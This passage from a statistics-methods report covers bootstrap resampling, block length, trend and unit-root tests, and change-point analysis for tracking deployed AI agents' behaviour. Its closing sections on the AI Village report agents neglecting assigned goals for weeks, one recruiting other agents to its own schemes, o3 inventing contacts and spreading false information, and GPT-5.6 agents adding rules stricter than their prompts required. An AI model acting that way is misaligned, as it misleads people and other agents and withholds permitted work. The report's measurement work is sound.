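2. Draw n/b blocks at random, putting each one back after drawing it.
3. Lay the blocks end to end in the order drawn, and cut off any days beyond n.
4. Calculate the average of this artificial record.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a few thousand times. The standard deviation of the averages is the standard error.
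6. For a 95 percent interval, subtract the mean of the artificial averages from each of them and find the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the differences. Subtract the upper percentile from the real average to get the lower limit, and the lower percentile to get the upper limit.

An invented 12-day record has scores of 4, 4, 5, 5, 7, 8, 9, 8, 7, 6, 5 and 4 percent, which average 6.0. It contains ten possible three-day blocks, and four draws fill an artificial record. If the computer draws the blocks that start on days 5, 2, 9 and 5, the artificial record averages 6.67 (first row of the table).

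| Method | Blocks drawn | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Moving block | 7, 8, 9 / 4, 5, 5 / 7, 6, 5 / 7, 8, 9 | 6.67 |
| Circular | 5, 4, 4 / 8, 9, 8 / 5, 5, 7 / 8, 7, 6 | 6.33 |
| Stationary | 6, 5 / 5, 7, 8, 9, 8 / 4 / 4, 4, 4 / 9 | 6.08 |

Over all possible draws, the moving-block averages have a standard deviation of 0.69. Shuffling single days of the same record would give 0.49.

The moving-block averages have a mean of 6.37, although the record's average is 6.0. Day 1 belongs to only one block and day 2 to two, while the days in the middle belong to three each. This record starts and ends low, so its low days appear too rarely. The *Time-series Bootstraps* documentation for the statistics library arch advises against the moving-block version for this reason. Step 6 reduces the effect of this bias by measuring the artificial averages from their own mean.

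The circular bootstrap, which Politis and Romano proposed in 1992, removes the problem by joining the last day to the first. A block can then start on any of the n days and run past the end. In the second row, the block starting on day 11 contains 5, 4, and then the 4 from day 1. Every day now belongs to three blocks, so the artificial averages have a mean of exactly 6.0. But a few blocks contain a step from day 12 to day 1 that never happened.

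A circular record still has a join after every third day, so it is not stationary, although the method assumes that the original process is. Politis and Romano solved this in *The stationary bootstrap* (1994) by giving the blocks random lengths from a geometric distribution. After each day, the computer either continues to the next real day or, with probability 1/b, jumps to a random day and starts a new block. For an average block length of three, someone could roll a die and jump on a 1 or a 2. In the third row, the blocks start on days 10, 4, 1, 12 and 7. The last block is cut short to keep the record at 12 days.

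All three methods create false neighbours, days that are adjacent in the artificial record but were not in the real one. In the first row of the table, the score drops overnight from 9 to 4, though it never changed by more than 2 overnight in the real record. False neighbours have little effect on an average but more on the lag-one autocorrelation. With ten-day blocks, about one neighbouring pair in ten is false, and an autocorrelation of 0.6 shrinks to about 0.54 in the artificial records. *Bootstraps for Time Series* (Bühlmann, 2002) recommends first pairing each day's score with the previous day's and then resampling blocks of these pairs, so that every pair in the artificial record really occurred.

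### How long a block should be

Block length involves the same trade as batch length: short blocks miss some of the dependence, and a record contains only a few long ones. Politis and White (2004), in *Automatic Block-Length Selection for the Dependent Bootstrap*, make this trade explicit. Write γ(k) for the autocovariance at lag k and L for the long-run variance. The bootstrap's estimate of L has approximately

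bias = −G/b and variance = (4/3) L² b/n, where G = 2 Σ k γ(k), with the sum running over k = 1, 2, 3 and so on.

The bias shrinks as b grows, and the variance increases. The mean squared error, which is the squared bias plus the variance, is smallest at

b = (3G² / 2L²)^(1/3) × n^(1/3).

For an AR(1), G equals 2σ²φ/(1 − φ)². In the invented example, G is 2 × 4 × 0.6/0.16 = 30 and L is 16. The first factor is the cube root of 2700/512, or 1.74, and the second is the cube root of 180, or 5.65. Their product is 9.8, so the best block length is about 10 days, and each artificial record consists of 18 blocks.

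With b = 10, the bias is −30/10, or −3. The estimate of L averages 13 instead of 16, and the standard error is 0.27 instead of 0.30, about 10 percent too small. The exact shortfall is slightly larger because the bootstrap measures the blocks' deviations from the record's own average, and the table includes this effect.

| Block length in days | Average estimate of L (true value 16) | Typical random error of the estimate | Resulting standard error (true value 0.30) |
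|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.9 | 0.6 | 0.15 |
| 5 | 10.0 | 3.1 | 0.24 |
| 10 | 12.1 | 4.4 | 0.26 |
| 20 | 12.7 | 6.2 | 0.27 |
| 30 | 12.4 | 7.5 | 0.26 |

Blocks of 20 or 30 days hardly reduce the shortfall and make the estimate much noisier. Even with the best block length, an analyst with 180 days could easily get a standard error of 0.21 or 0.30.

Because of the factor n^(1/3), the best block length doubles only when the record becomes eight times as long, which for this agent would take almost four years. The typical error in L, relative to L, halves over the same period. A common shortcut sets b equal to n^(1/3) and ignores the other factor. Here it gives blocks of six days and a standard error of about 0.24, which is 18 percent too small. In one of Bühlmann's simulations with 512 observations, the shortcut gave blocks of 8, while a method that used the data typically chose 22.

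An analyst with a real record does not know G or L. Politis and White estimate both from the autocorrelations, and decide as follows how many of these to use:

1. Plot the estimated autocorrelations with a band of ±2√(log₁₀ n / n) around zero. For 180 days, the band is ±0.22.
2. Find the smallest lag m after which at least five autocorrelations in a row lie inside the band.
3. Estimate G and L from the lags below 2m, with full weight up to m and weights that then fall in a straight line to zero.
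4. Put the estimates into the formula for b.

The result can depend on small details. In the invented example, the true autocorrelation at lag three is 0.216, just inside the band, so a record whose estimated autocorrelations equalled the true ones would give m = 2 and blocks of only 7 days. Politis and White show a simulated series of 500 observations for which the rule gives m = 6. Requiring six lags inside the band instead of five would give 12, and a slightly wider band would give 1. They advise looking at the plot and preferring the smaller value in doubtful cases.

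Patton, Politis and White (2009), in *Correction to "Automatic Block-Length Selection for the Dependent Bootstrap"*, corrected a constant in the block-length formula for the stationary bootstrap after Daniel Nordman found an error in the underlying theory. The formula for the circular bootstrap stayed the same. With the correction, the best average block length for the stationary bootstrap in the invented example is 8.6 days. The stationary bootstrap's random block lengths add noise, so in long records its mean squared error is about 1.3 times that of the circular bootstrap. The 2004 article gave this ratio as between two and three.

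The correction also reports rerun simulations. For an AR(1) with φ = 0.7 and 200 observations, the automatic rule chose circular blocks that averaged 90 percent of the best length, with a standard deviation of about a third of that length. The estimate of L averaged 8.2 with circular blocks and 7.7 with the stationary bootstrap, while the true value was 11.1. Standard errors based on these averages would be about 14 and 17 percent too small, so the shortfall in the invented example is typical for a record of this length.

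### Alternatives to blocks

Subsampling uses the same stretches of b days but does not join them. The analyst calculates the statistic on every stretch, subtracts the statistic's value for the whole record, and multiplies the differences by √(b/n) to account for the record's greater length. The spread of the results estimates the sampling error.

Subsampling and the moving-block bootstrap give essentially the same standard error for an average. Politis and White list the overlapping batch means estimator and Bartlett's spectral estimator, whose weights decline linearly, as other names for the same estimator. Agreement among all four therefore doesn't confirm the standard error.

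Subsampling is useful for unusual statistics. Politis, Romano and Wolf describe the conditions it requires as extremely weak, and they include series that may not be stationary. However, a statistic can behave very differently when computed from ten days of data than from 180. For a process with φ = 0.6, the last section's bias formula, −(1 + 3φ)/n, gives −0.28 for a ten-day stretch, so estimates of φ from such stretches would average only about 0.3. When Bühlmann estimated the variance of a lag-one autocorrelation from 512 observations, the block bootstrap clearly outperformed subsampling with the same block length. He advises against subsampling wherever the bootstrap is known to work.

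The autoregressive sieve bootstrap replaces blocks with an equation. It has four steps:

1. Fit an autoregression, in which each day depends on the previous p days. The Akaike criterion, which penalises extra terms, chooses p.
2. Calculate the residuals, the part of each day's score that the equation does not predict, and subtract their mean.
3. Draw residuals at random and feed them through the equation to build a new series. Start it long before day 1, so that the starting values have no effect, and keep the last n days.
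4. Calculate the average, and repeat.

The artificial records have no false joins, and the dependence within them can last longer than any block. In the invented example, where an AR(1) is the true model, estimates of L from a one-lag sieve average close to 16. This removes most of the bias, but the typical random error is still about 5, slightly more than with ten-day blocks. With half a year of data, the sieve's advantage over blocks is smaller than the theory for long records suggests.

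The sieve can fail when a linear equation does not describe the process. Bühlmann tested both methods on the median of 512 simulated observations. The sieve was clearly better for a linear process, but for a nonlinear one it was biased and blocks did better. He thinks it is difficult to tell from a record whether the process is linear. The danger is smaller for a plain average, because its standard error depends only on the autocorrelations, and a long enough autoregression can reproduce these even if the process is nonlinear.

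Anthony Davison and David Hinkley combined the two methods. They fit an autoregression, resample its residuals in blocks, and run the resampled residuals through the fitted equation to generate a new series. The equation accounts for most of the dependence, and the blocks preserve some of the rest. This seems a sensible choice for a few months of daily scores.

An analyst can also simulate entire histories from a fitted model, drawing the random shocks from the model too. The model can include features that blocks and sieves leave out, such as separate terms for the agent's behaviour and the auditors' scoring error, or the days when nobody audited. The simulated histories can also contain a worse spell than any in the record. But if the model is wrong, the results can be wrong too. For the earlier variant with scoring error, simulating from a plain AR(1) with φ = 0.6 would reproduce the wrong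 standard error of 0.30 instead of 0.39.

*Model-free Bootstrap for a General Class of Stationary Time Series* (2019) assumes less. It transforms the scores to follow a normal distribution, uses their estimated correlations to make them nearly independent, resamples them, and then reverses both steps. This helps with skewed percentages that can't fall below zero. But its theory covers only series obtained by transforming a normally distributed process, which would exclude an agent that switches between two distinct habits.

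### Coverage in short records

The coverage of a 95 percent interval is how often such intervals contain the true value over many records. For ten-day blocks in the invented example, the estimate's low average and random error together imply coverage of about 90 percent, so the interval would miss the agent's long-run mean about one time in ten instead of one in twenty.

Bühlmann's simulations with 128 observations gave a worse result. Nominal 90 percent intervals from the block bootstrap contained the true value in 71 percent of the simulated series, and a standard correction for bias and skewness raised this only to 75 percent. Each observation was a yes or no, recording whether an underlying AR(1) with φ = 0.8 was above zero. The lag-one autocorrelation of such a series is about 0.6, as in the invented example, but the correlations fade more slowly.

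A Markov model whose memory length varied with the recent past did about as well, at 74 percent. It reached 84 percent with a double bootstrap, which resamples each artificial record again to estimate how often the intervals fail, then widens them. The widened intervals were 40 percent longer than those from blocks. The study used only 100 series, so each percentage has a sampling error of about four points. Bühlmann considers the double bootstrap unpromising for blocks because the second round of resampling copies the false joins made in the first.

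Another correction is to studentise, or divide each artificial record's error by that record's own standard error. The percentiles of these ratios replace 1.96. A record with an unusually small standard error produces large ratios, so the interval allows for uncertainty in the standard error. Shao compared such intervals with others on series of 50 observations, using blocks of 1 to 15. The studentised block bootstrap covered the mean well at every block length. At φ = 0.8, it did better than his own self-normalised method, but its intervals were wider. Without studentising, block intervals were about as narrow as those from the normal distribution.

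*Fixed-b Subsampling and Block Bootstrap* (2012) applies the fixed-b approach to resampling. It replaces the 5 percent cut-off for the resampling p-value with a stricter one that depends on the block's share of the record (5.6 percent for a ten-day block in a 180-day record). Its corrections for 95 percent intervals extend to blocks of a fifth of the record. For 99 percent intervals, the stricter cut-off was mostly zero once blocks reached about 15 percent of the record, so no correction was available.

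For a half-year record, studentised or recalibrated intervals are therefore safer than the plain percentiles in step 6, though they are wider.

### Where blocks fail, and what to do instead

Künsch's method assumes that the record is stationary and that dependence fades within a block. *Convolved subsampling estimation with applications to block bootstrap* (2017) shows that the method remains valid for averages under many weaker versions of these conditions, but a deployment history can violate even the weaker versions.

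A trend is the most obvious violation. One example is the agent whose rate climbs from 3 to 9 percent over 180 days, with independent daily noise of variance 1.0. The block bootstrap draws blocks at random, so early blocks at 3 or 4 percent can land next to late blocks at 8 or 9 percent. The artificial records have no trend, and their averages differ mainly because they contain different numbers of late blocks. The bootstrap standard error is about 0.4, whereas the noise around the trend would produce only 0.07. The interval is also centred on 6 percent, although the agent's rate is now 9 percent.

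The fix is to separate the trend from the fluctuations and resample only the fluctuations. Bühlmann does this with 814 monthly ozone measurements from Arosa in Switzerland. He removes the seasonal pattern, estimates a smooth trend and a changing spread, then subtracts the trend and divides by the spread. He resamples the resulting standardised residuals using both a block bootstrap and a sieve bootstrap. To get an interval around the trend, an analyst would add the trend back to each artificial record.

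To test whether there is a trend, Bühlmann adds the residuals to a constant instead and estimates the trend again in 19 artificial records. If the real curve is the most extreme of the 20, the result is significant at the 5 percent level. The ozone series showed a clear decline, and 9-month blocks, 25-month blocks and the sieve all led to much the same conclusion. In an agent's history, though, a very flexible trend line would follow the bad spells and leave residuals that look too small and too independent.

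Dependence that outlasts the block is harder to correct for. If φ were 0.9 in the invented example, ten-day blocks would give a standard error about 40 percent too small. The formula would give 29-day blocks, but a record would hold only about six of them. *Block Sampling under Strong Dependence* explains that in a long-memory process, the error of an average may no longer shrink in proportion to 1/√n or follow a normal distribution. Bühlmann notes that blocks can still work for an average with a normal limit, but only with a correction factor that is usually unknown.

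A resampled record also contains only days that occurred. The guesser with a 1 percent daily chance of learning to confirm would go 180 days without switching about one time in six. In that case, the agent guesses in every block, and so in every artificial record. Likewise, if a history has no serious incidents, every artificial history drawn from it has none either, and the interval for the incident rate runs from zero to zero. Changing the block length can't fix this, so the analyst has to bring in a model of the switching or evidence from other agents.

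Task changes, such as the AI Village's weekly goals, are easier to handle. A hard goal can affect a whole week of scores. Suppose half of the daily variance of 4.0 comes from the week's task and the other half is independent from day to day. The true standard error over 180 days is again 0.30. Ten-day blocks start anywhere in the week and combine parts of two or three tasks, so they give about 0.26. Resampling whole weeks with replacement gives 0.29. This method treats each task as a single observation, which is correct if the tasks are unrelated.

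If problems carry over from one task to the next through the agent's memory, the analyst can draw two or three consecutive tasks at a time. If tasks differ in length, she should divide total departures by total audited decisions in each artificial record, because averaging the task averages would give a two-day task as much weight as a two-week one. Drawing whole weeks also preserves the weekly working pattern, since shorter blocks may put a Wednesday right before a Monday.

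### Resampling whole episodes and runs

Recent experiments on agents often avoid choosing a block length by resampling whole episodes. *Computation, Not Memory* (Mouseli and Moayedi, 2026) tested agents in a small file system where background events lock and unlock files. The agents had to move unlocked files and leave locked ones alone, with at most eight turns per episode in the main experiment. The study ran 500 episodes per condition with one model and 300 with each of the others. Commands in the same episode are not independent, because an agent that has lost track of a lock may keep making the same error. The study therefore computed all its confidence intervals by resampling whole episodes.

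For one condition, the computer draws 500 episodes with replacement and takes all the commands in each. It then divides the number of commands that broke a lock by the number of attempts to move or delete a file. Because the method keeps each episode whole, it allows any form of dependence within an episode. Each numbered episode started from the same file state in every condition, so the researchers could also compare conditions episode by episode. For one model, writing out reasoning before each action lowered the violation rate from 22.8 percent to between 1.4 and 2.3 percent. In longer episodes of sixteen turns, keeping the earlier reasoning in view lowered the rate by a further 2.8 percentage points (interval 0.6 to 5.1).

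The laboratory can do the same with its 20 compressed runs by drawing 20 with replacement, averaging their means, and repeating. This again gives a standard error of about 0.22 for its average. For AgingBench, the same method would resample the 18 timelines.

Resampling whole histories only works when there are many of them. With k histories, the bootstrap standard error is too small by a factor of √((k − 1)/k), which makes it less than 3 percent too small for 20 histories but 18 percent too small for three. Three histories also allow only ten different resamples, and one draw in nine contains the same history three times. With one history, every resample is identical, so the bootstrap standard error is zero.

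Cutting a single history into blocks avoids a variance estimate of zero, but the blocks all come from the same agent, so they contain no information about variation between deployments, however many resampled histories are generated. In the invented example, the averages of 10,000 resampled histories have a standard deviation of about 0.26, which reflects only how much this agent's average would vary over another 180 days of the same behaviour.

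## Telling drift from random wandering and from changes made by operators

Scores that rise for six months may come from steady drift, random wandering, or a single edit to the agent's prompt. The cause matters when comparing the history with compressed runs, because a laboratory can copy an operator's edit into its runs on the matching simulated day, but the runs should produce the agent's own drift without help.

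### Three processes behind one rising curve

Let each day's score be a level plus temporary noise, x(t) = m(t) + u(t). The noise is the AR(1) from the invented example, with a standard deviation of 2.0 and φ = 0.6. The three processes differ only in the level m(t):

- Trend: m(t) = a + bt. The level moves by the same amount b every day.
- Random walk: m(t) = m(t−1) + η(t). Each day adds a random shock η, up or down, that never fades.
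- Step: m(t) = a + dD(t), where D(t) is 0 up to day T and 1 afterwards. The level jumps once, by d.

A memory that slowly fills with similar entries could produce a trend in the agent's behaviour. Accidental, lasting changes to memory, such as forgetting a Twitter account, could produce something like a random walk if each one permanently shifts that behaviour a little.

Suppose a straight line fitted to 180 days of scores rises by 4 points, from 4 to 8 percent. A steady trend of 0.022 points a day would produce this rise. A step of 2.7 points after day 90 would too, because a line fitted through a step in the middle of a record rises by 1.5 times the step. A random walk with daily shocks of 0.3 points could also produce it, because its level typically moves by 0.3 × √180, or 4.0 points, over 180 days, though it is just as likely to fall as to rise.

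The three models give very different forecasts of the rate on day 360. The trend gives 12 percent, and the step gives 7.3 percent, the level after the jump. For the random walk, the best forecast is the level on day 180, with a typical error of 4 points.

A percentage can't wander without limit because it must stay between 0 and 100. But a daily AR(1) process with φ = 0.99 takes about 69 days to lose half of a deviation from its mean, so over half a year it looks much like a random walk.

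A series can also mix these processes. Campbell and Perron (1991), in *Pitfalls and Opportunities*, a survey for economists, describe a series that is the sum of a random walk and a stationary process, and they measure persistence by how much of a shock remains in the long run. Permanent shocks of 0.05 points a day would be invisible under daily noise of 2.0 points, but they would still move the level by about 0.7 points over 180 days and 1.3 over 720.

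### Why regression finds false trends

Ordinary regression tests a slope as if the noise were independent from day to day. In the invented example with no trend, the fitted line's rise over 180 days has a standard error of about 1.0 point, but the ordinary formula gives 0.5. An analyst using that formula would find a significant trend about one time in three instead of one in twenty. With φ = 0.9, it would be about two times in three.

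A long-run variance estimate largely fixes this if the noise is stationary and its dependence fades quickly, but not if the level wanders. Granger and Newbold (1974), in *Spurious Regressions in Econometrics*, simulated 100 pairs of unrelated 50-step random walks and regressed one walk in each pair on the other. The usual t test at the 5 percent level found a relationship in about three quarters of the pairs. The t statistics averaged 4.5 in absolute value, where valid ones would average 0.8, so the cut-off for significance should have been 11.2 instead of 2. With five unrelated walks as explanatory variables, the test found a relationship 96 percent of the time.

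Their simulations also included random walks with independent noise added, much as auditors' scoring errors would add noise to a wandering agent's record. The false alarm rate was still 64 percent with one explanatory series.

A random walk can appear to follow a trend over time, just as it can appear related to another random walk. It spends long stretches far from where it started, so a line fitted to it nearly always slopes. Nelson and Kang (1983), in *Pitfalls in the use of Time as an Explanatory Variable in Regression*, found that a straight line "explains" around 44 percent of the variance of a trendless random walk, however long the record. A standard correction for autocorrelation only partly reduced the bias towards finding a trend.

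Removing the line leaves a false cycle in the residuals. *Spurious Periodicity in Inappropriately Detrended Time Series* (Nelson and Kang, 1981) reports that the cycle's period is about 0.83 times the length of the record. An analyst with 180 days of data would see a five-month cycle in the agent's behaviour, and one with 360 days would see a ten-month cycle.

*HAR Testing for Spurious Regression in Trend* (Phillips, Wang and Zhang, 2019) compares three t tests on random walks. As the record grows, the probability of finding a significant trend approaches one for both the ordinary test and the usual test with a long-run variance estimate. The fixed-b version can control its false alarm rate if the analyst uses critical values derived for random walks. But this control fails as the number of fitted trend terms grows, which is a good reason to test a straight line rather than a flexible curve.

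The evidence for a trend in the record whose line rises by 4 points therefore depends on the assumed noise. If the fluctuations are temporary, the rise is about four standard errors. If the level also undergoes permanent daily shocks of 0.3 points, the standard error is about 4.5 points, so the rise is unremarkable.

Granger and Newbold recommend analysing day-to-day changes as well as levels and interpreting the two together. Using changes instead of levels reduced the false alarm rate for a pair of random walks from 76 to 8 percent. This has a serious drawback for noisy daily scores, because the average change depends only on the first and last days.

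### Unit-root and stationarity tests

A unit-root test asks whether shocks fade at all. The name refers to an autoregression with φ = 1, which is a random walk. David Dickey and Wayne Fuller's test fits the regression

x(t) − x(t−1) = α + βt + πx(t−1) + e(t), where π = φ − 1.

If scores fluctuate around a line, a high score tends to be followed by a fall, so π is negative. For a random walk, π is zero. The analyst divides the estimate of π by its standard error and rejects the random walk if the result is below about −3.4. The normal distribution's cut-off would reject far too many true random walks, because a random walk also appears to return to a line fitted through it. Campbell and Perron stress that the regression must include βt whenever a steady trend is a possible alternative.

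In the invented example, the statistic would average about −7 over 180 days, so the test would almost always reject a random walk. With only 30 days, it would reject one about two times in five. Noise that fades slowly is much harder to tell from a random walk. With φ = 0.95, half of a disturbance is gone in two weeks, yet even with 180 days the test would fail to reject a random walk about four times in five. Hourly scores would hardly help. There would be 24 times as many observations, but each hour's scores would keep correspondingly more of the previous hour's deviation than daily scores keep of the previous day's.

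Scoring error and operator edits bias the test in opposite directions. Scoring error lowers the autocorrelation, so a random walk can look stationary. Adding several past changes in the score to the regression reduces this problem. An operator's edit makes a stationary record look like a random walk, because the scores never return to their old level. Campbell and Perron treat such an event as a rare "big shock" and add a step to the trend function at the date it occurred. The test then applies only to the ordinary daily shocks, but it needs different critical values.

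Stationarity tests start from the opposite assumption, that the record is stationary. One is the KPSS test, which Kwiatkowski, Phillips, Schmidt and Shin published in 1992. For a record without a trend, its statistic is the W of Shao's method divided by an estimate of the long-run variance. A wandering level makes the running totals in W large, so the analyst rejects stationarity when the statistic exceeds 0.463, or a smaller threshold if a linear trend was removed first.

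The test's weak point is again its estimate of the long-run variance. With φ = 0.95 and the 17-day limit recommended earlier, the Newey–West estimate would average at most a third of the true value, so the statistic would be much too large and the test would often reject a stationary record.

Often neither test rejects, so the record can't settle the question. Economists have the same difficulty with far longer records. Charles Nelson and Charles Plosser tested 14 annual series in 1982, and *Confidence intervals for the largest autoregressive root in macroeconomic time series* notes that the test rejected a random walk only for unemployment. The paper instead computes an interval for the persistence of each series, and many of these intervals are wide. Reporting an interval seems better for a deployment history too. If the interval for φ runs from 0.85 to 1.0, readers can see that the trend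 result depends on an assumption that can't be checked with the data.

### The AI Village and its changes

Operator changes are easier to deal with, because somebody knows when they happened. The AI Village's operators usually set a new goal on Mondays, and the dataset lists about 45 goals. AI Digest's timeline for 2025 shows that other changes often came on the same day as a new goal or within days of it.

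| Date in 2025 | Goal | Other changes |
|---|---|---|
| July 18 | New: design a benchmark | Running time rose from two to three hours a day |
| August 18 | New: complete many games | Three agents joined |
| September 8 | New: run an experiment on people | Claude Opus 4 left |
| October 22 | Third day of reducing poverty | Running time rose to four hours, and Claude Haiku 4.5 joined |

The running time has since reached eight hours, according to the project's newsletter, AI Village.

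Even the maintainers' dates can conflict. Binksmith says human viewers could write in the agents' group chat from April to August 2025, but Tekofsky, in *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?*, says the operators closed the chat to them midway through a merchandise sales contest that ran from June 26 to mid-July. So the agents lost their human helpers either shortly before July 18, when their working day got longer, or some weeks after it. An analyst could probably settle this from the dataset's timestamped chat messages.

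AI Digest tells researchers to read its changelog before drawing conclusions about behaviour over time. The changelog covers edits to prompts, tools, memory and models, and outsiders depend on it because the scaffolding code is private. They also need the separate table of goals and the chat, where the operators post one to four steering messages in a typical week.

AI Village reports that many agents have shown goal drift over time. Its two main examples are Gemini 2.5 Pro, which came to believe that its environment was faulty or hostile, and DeepSeek-V3.2, which tried to win other agents over to its own schemes instead of working on the assigned goal. Tekofsky adds that o3 and GPT-5 neglected their goals for weeks to work on spreadsheets.

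These reports are good evidence that agents can neglect an assigned goal for weeks and that a false belief can outlast several goals. They don't show how often either happens, and the maintainers chose the most notable cases among 27 agents. Tekofsky describes the Village's events as existence proofs rather than controlled measurements, since each model has only one instance with one memory. During the merchandise contest, Gemini wrote repeated interface errors into its memory and came to expect its next misclick to be a system bug too. Tekofsky asks whether a fresh copy would have developed the same habit. If every copy would, the habit is drift that a compressed run should reproduce, but if only an unlucky copy would, it is closer to a random walk.

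Changes in the roster can also create an apparent trend. Tekofsky finds that agents from late 2025 stay on task better than those from early 2025, but the two groups are mostly different models. The operators removed o3 after it had spread false information for months. An average over the whole Village could improve when o3 was removed, even if no remaining agent behaved better.

An operator's edit may also lead agents to change their behaviour more than the edit required. In the winter, the operators changed the prompts to stop agents from sending people unsolicited messages. By the following summer, agents running GPT-5.6 were setting themselves stricter limits than the prompts required, and one had filled its memory with rules against bothering anyone. The edit might have led to this, but GPT-5.6 joined after the edit, so there is no earlier behaviour to compare with.

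### Estimating the effect of one edit

A record with a known change date is called an interrupted time series. Segmented regression estimates what happened at that date, day T:

x(t) = β₀ + β₁t + β₂D(t) + β₃(t − T)D(t) + u(t)

- β₀ is the level at the start of the record.
- β₁ is the daily trend before the edit.
- β₂ is the jump at the edit, measured from where the old trend would have led.
- β₃ is the change in the daily trend after the edit.
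- u(t) is AR(1) noise.

The equation combines two trend functions that Campbell and Perron give separately, one with a change of level and one with a change of slope. To fit it, the analyst estimates φ from the residuals of an ordinary regression, subtracts from each variable φ times its value the previous day, and refits the equation. She repeats this until φ stops changing.

Suppose the operator of the invented agent rewrote its system prompt after day 90. *Inherited Goal Drift* warns that minor adjustments to a prompt can cause consistent differences in behaviour, so a jump in the scores would not be surprising. The scores are flat in each half, averaging 5.0 percent before the edit and 7.0 percent after it, and the overall mean is still 6.0 percent.

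The jump accounts for 1.0 of the daily variance of 4.0, and for about 1.0 of the covariance of 2.4 between neighbouring days. The remaining noise has a variance of 3.0 and a covariance of about 1.4, which gives an autocorrelation of about 0.47. Part of the original autocorrelation of 0.6 came from the edit, because days on the same side of the edit resemble each other.

| Model | Estimated jump | Standard error | 95 percent interval |
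|---|---|---|---|
| Independent days, no trend | 2.0 | 0.26 | 1.5 to 2.5 |
| Dependent days, no trend | 2.0 | 0.42 | 1.2 to 2.8 |
| Dependent days, trend allowed | 2.0 | 0.83 | 0.4 to 3.6 |

Allowing for a trend doubles the standard error because a steady rise and a jump in the middle look alike. Dropping the trend terms would narrow the interval, but the 90 days before the edit don't provide enough evidence to justify doing so. The estimated rise over those days has a standard error of about 1 point, so the level could have risen by 2 points before the edit.

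The equation also assumes that an edit takes effect immediately. An agent may follow its old notes for a while afterward, so the analyst might leave out the two weeks after day 90. Doing so discards the data in which the jump is easiest to see.

Operators often step in because an agent is doing badly, which makes almost any remedy look effective. If the invented agent's rate is 10 percent on the day of an intervention, then with φ = 0.6 it should fall to 8.4 percent by the next day and 6.1 percent after a week, even if the intervention has no effect.

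AI Village's *Saving Gemini* describes an intervention in which the operators asked the other agents to help Gemini 2.5 Pro, which believed that an adversary controlled its computer. Within nine minutes, Gemini agreed that everything worked. Its memory still contained the correction at the end of the day and a week later. It accepted assigned goals again, although it was no better at achieving them. The memory entries are stronger evidence than the timing because they show how the effect could have lasted, but they come from one agent on one occasion.

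### Searching for a change with no recorded date

If nobody logged a change, the analyst can calculate the t statistic for a jump on each possible date and take the largest. She usually leaves out the first and last 15 percent of the record, where there would be too few days on one side of the jump. This leaves about 126 dates in a 180-day history.

The largest of 126 statistics is often large by chance. Even with a correct standard error, a search using the usual cut-off of 1.96 would find a false jump about two times in five. Donald Andrews calculated the correct cut-offs in 1993, and the one for a single change of level is about 3. Dividing the 5 percent error rate among 126 tests would give a cut-off of about 3.5, which is too strict because tests for neighbouring dates use nearly the same data.

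In the table above, the jump is 4.7 standard errors when no trend is fitted, which would be large enough even if the analyst had found the date by searching the data. With a trend fitted, the jump is 2.4 standard errors, which is enough only if the date came from the changelog.

Software that looks for several changes usually minimises the sum of squared residuals, divided by the noise variance, plus a fixed penalty for each jump. A common penalty is 2 log n, or about 10 for 180 days. This penalty assumes independent noise, so with the example's φ of 0.6 the software would report bad spells as jumps. Dividing by the long-run variance instead is equivalent to multiplying the penalty by four.

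Even with a dated log of changes, testing many of them can produce false findings. If none of the Village's 45 or so goal changes had any effect, testing each at the 5 percent level would still produce about two false findings on average.

The search also gives only a rough date. For a jump of 2.0 in the invented example, the 95 percent interval extends about 23 days either side of the estimate, by a standard approximation. In the Village, that interval would contain six or seven Mondays, and a new goal started on most of them.

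A sudden jump might come from the agents themselves rather than from the operators. AI Digest's *Pick your own goal (agents bid 3.7 Sonnet farewell)* describes how, in February 2026, the Village agents corrected a misconception they had held for a year about who could publish pages on GitHub. Their success rate at publishing websites could have jumped that week without anyone editing a prompt.

### When an edit coincides with a new goal

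Suppose the invented agent also got a new goal on day 91. The analyst could add a term γG(t) for the goal, but G(t) equals D(t) on every day, so the two terms combine into (β₂ + γ)D(t). The analyst can estimate the sum, 2.0, but not β₂ and γ separately. More days of data won't help while both changes remain in force.

A longer record does help if the goal ends and the operator's edit stays. In the earlier variant, half of the daily variance comes from the week's task. The change of task alone then typically makes two weeks differ by 2.0 points, so comparing the week before the edit with the week after it can't separate the edit's effect from the task's. With thirteen weekly tasks on each side, the standard error of the difference falls to about 0.6 points.

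Comparing behavior before and after an edit works only if the tasks in both periods are of the same kind. In the Village, goals in the spring of 2025 could last for weeks and viewers could help, while most later goals lasted about a week and the agents worked alone. Averaging over goals would not separate the effect of longer hours from the effects of these other changes.

A goal change can also leave a trace in memory. When the operators launched a second charity fundraiser in April 2026, they suggested in their message that the agents record the end of the previous goal in memory (AI Digest, *Choose a charity and raise as much money as you can*, 2026). *Long-term Measurements* (2026) points out that the goals of the people an agent works for can also shift considerably over months, and those shifts would not appear in a changelog of the scaffolding.

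### Fixed probes, comparison agents and frozen components

A fixed probe is a set of test tasks that the operator repeats unchanged throughout the deployment. If the live error rate rises while the probe score stays flat, the most likely cause is a change in the work or the users. If both get worse, the cause is more likely in the agent or its scaffolding. *Machine Psychometrics* (2026) proposes repeating the same tests, or a calibrated rotating version of them, and storing each result with the model version, tools, memory policy and prompts in use at the time.

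The probe must not change what it measures. An agent may do better on the probe this month because it remembers the same probe from last month. The operator can avoid this by running the probe on a copy of the agent's memory and deleting the copy afterwards.

Repeating a real task is a poor substitute because the conditions around it can change. The Village agents raised $1,984 for charity in 2025 and $510 on nearly the same task in 2026. AI Village's *More capable AI, less money raised* (2026) says the newer agents were far more capable and attributes the fall mainly to less interest from human viewers. The chat was also closed by then, and AI fundraisers were no longer a novelty.

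A comparison agent goes through the same weeks without the edit. Suppose a second agent, doing the same weekly tasks, went from 5.5 to 6.8 percent while the edited one went from 5.0 to 7.0. The estimated effect of the edit is then 2.0 − 1.3, or 0.7 points. If the two agents' noise is unrelated, the standard error is about 0.6, and the interval runs from −0.5 to 1.9. Any fluctuations the agents share cancel out, which makes the comparison more precise.

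The Village has had a pair like this. Binksmith reports that the operators ran a second instance of Claude Opus 4.5 with different scaffolding and noticed no major difference in competence over four months. This is evidence against a large scaffolding effect, but operators relying on informal impressions could easily miss a difference of one or two percentage points in an error rate.

The comparison agent must also be unaffected by the edit, which is difficult to ensure when agents talk to each other. When o3 invented a list of 93 contacts, the other agents believed it, and Tekofsky estimates that this wasted more than eight hours. An edit that made one agent more persuasive could similarly change how every agent in its deployment behaves. Operators with several separate deployments can get a better comparison by randomly choosing which deployments get the edit first, on a day when no goal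 changes.

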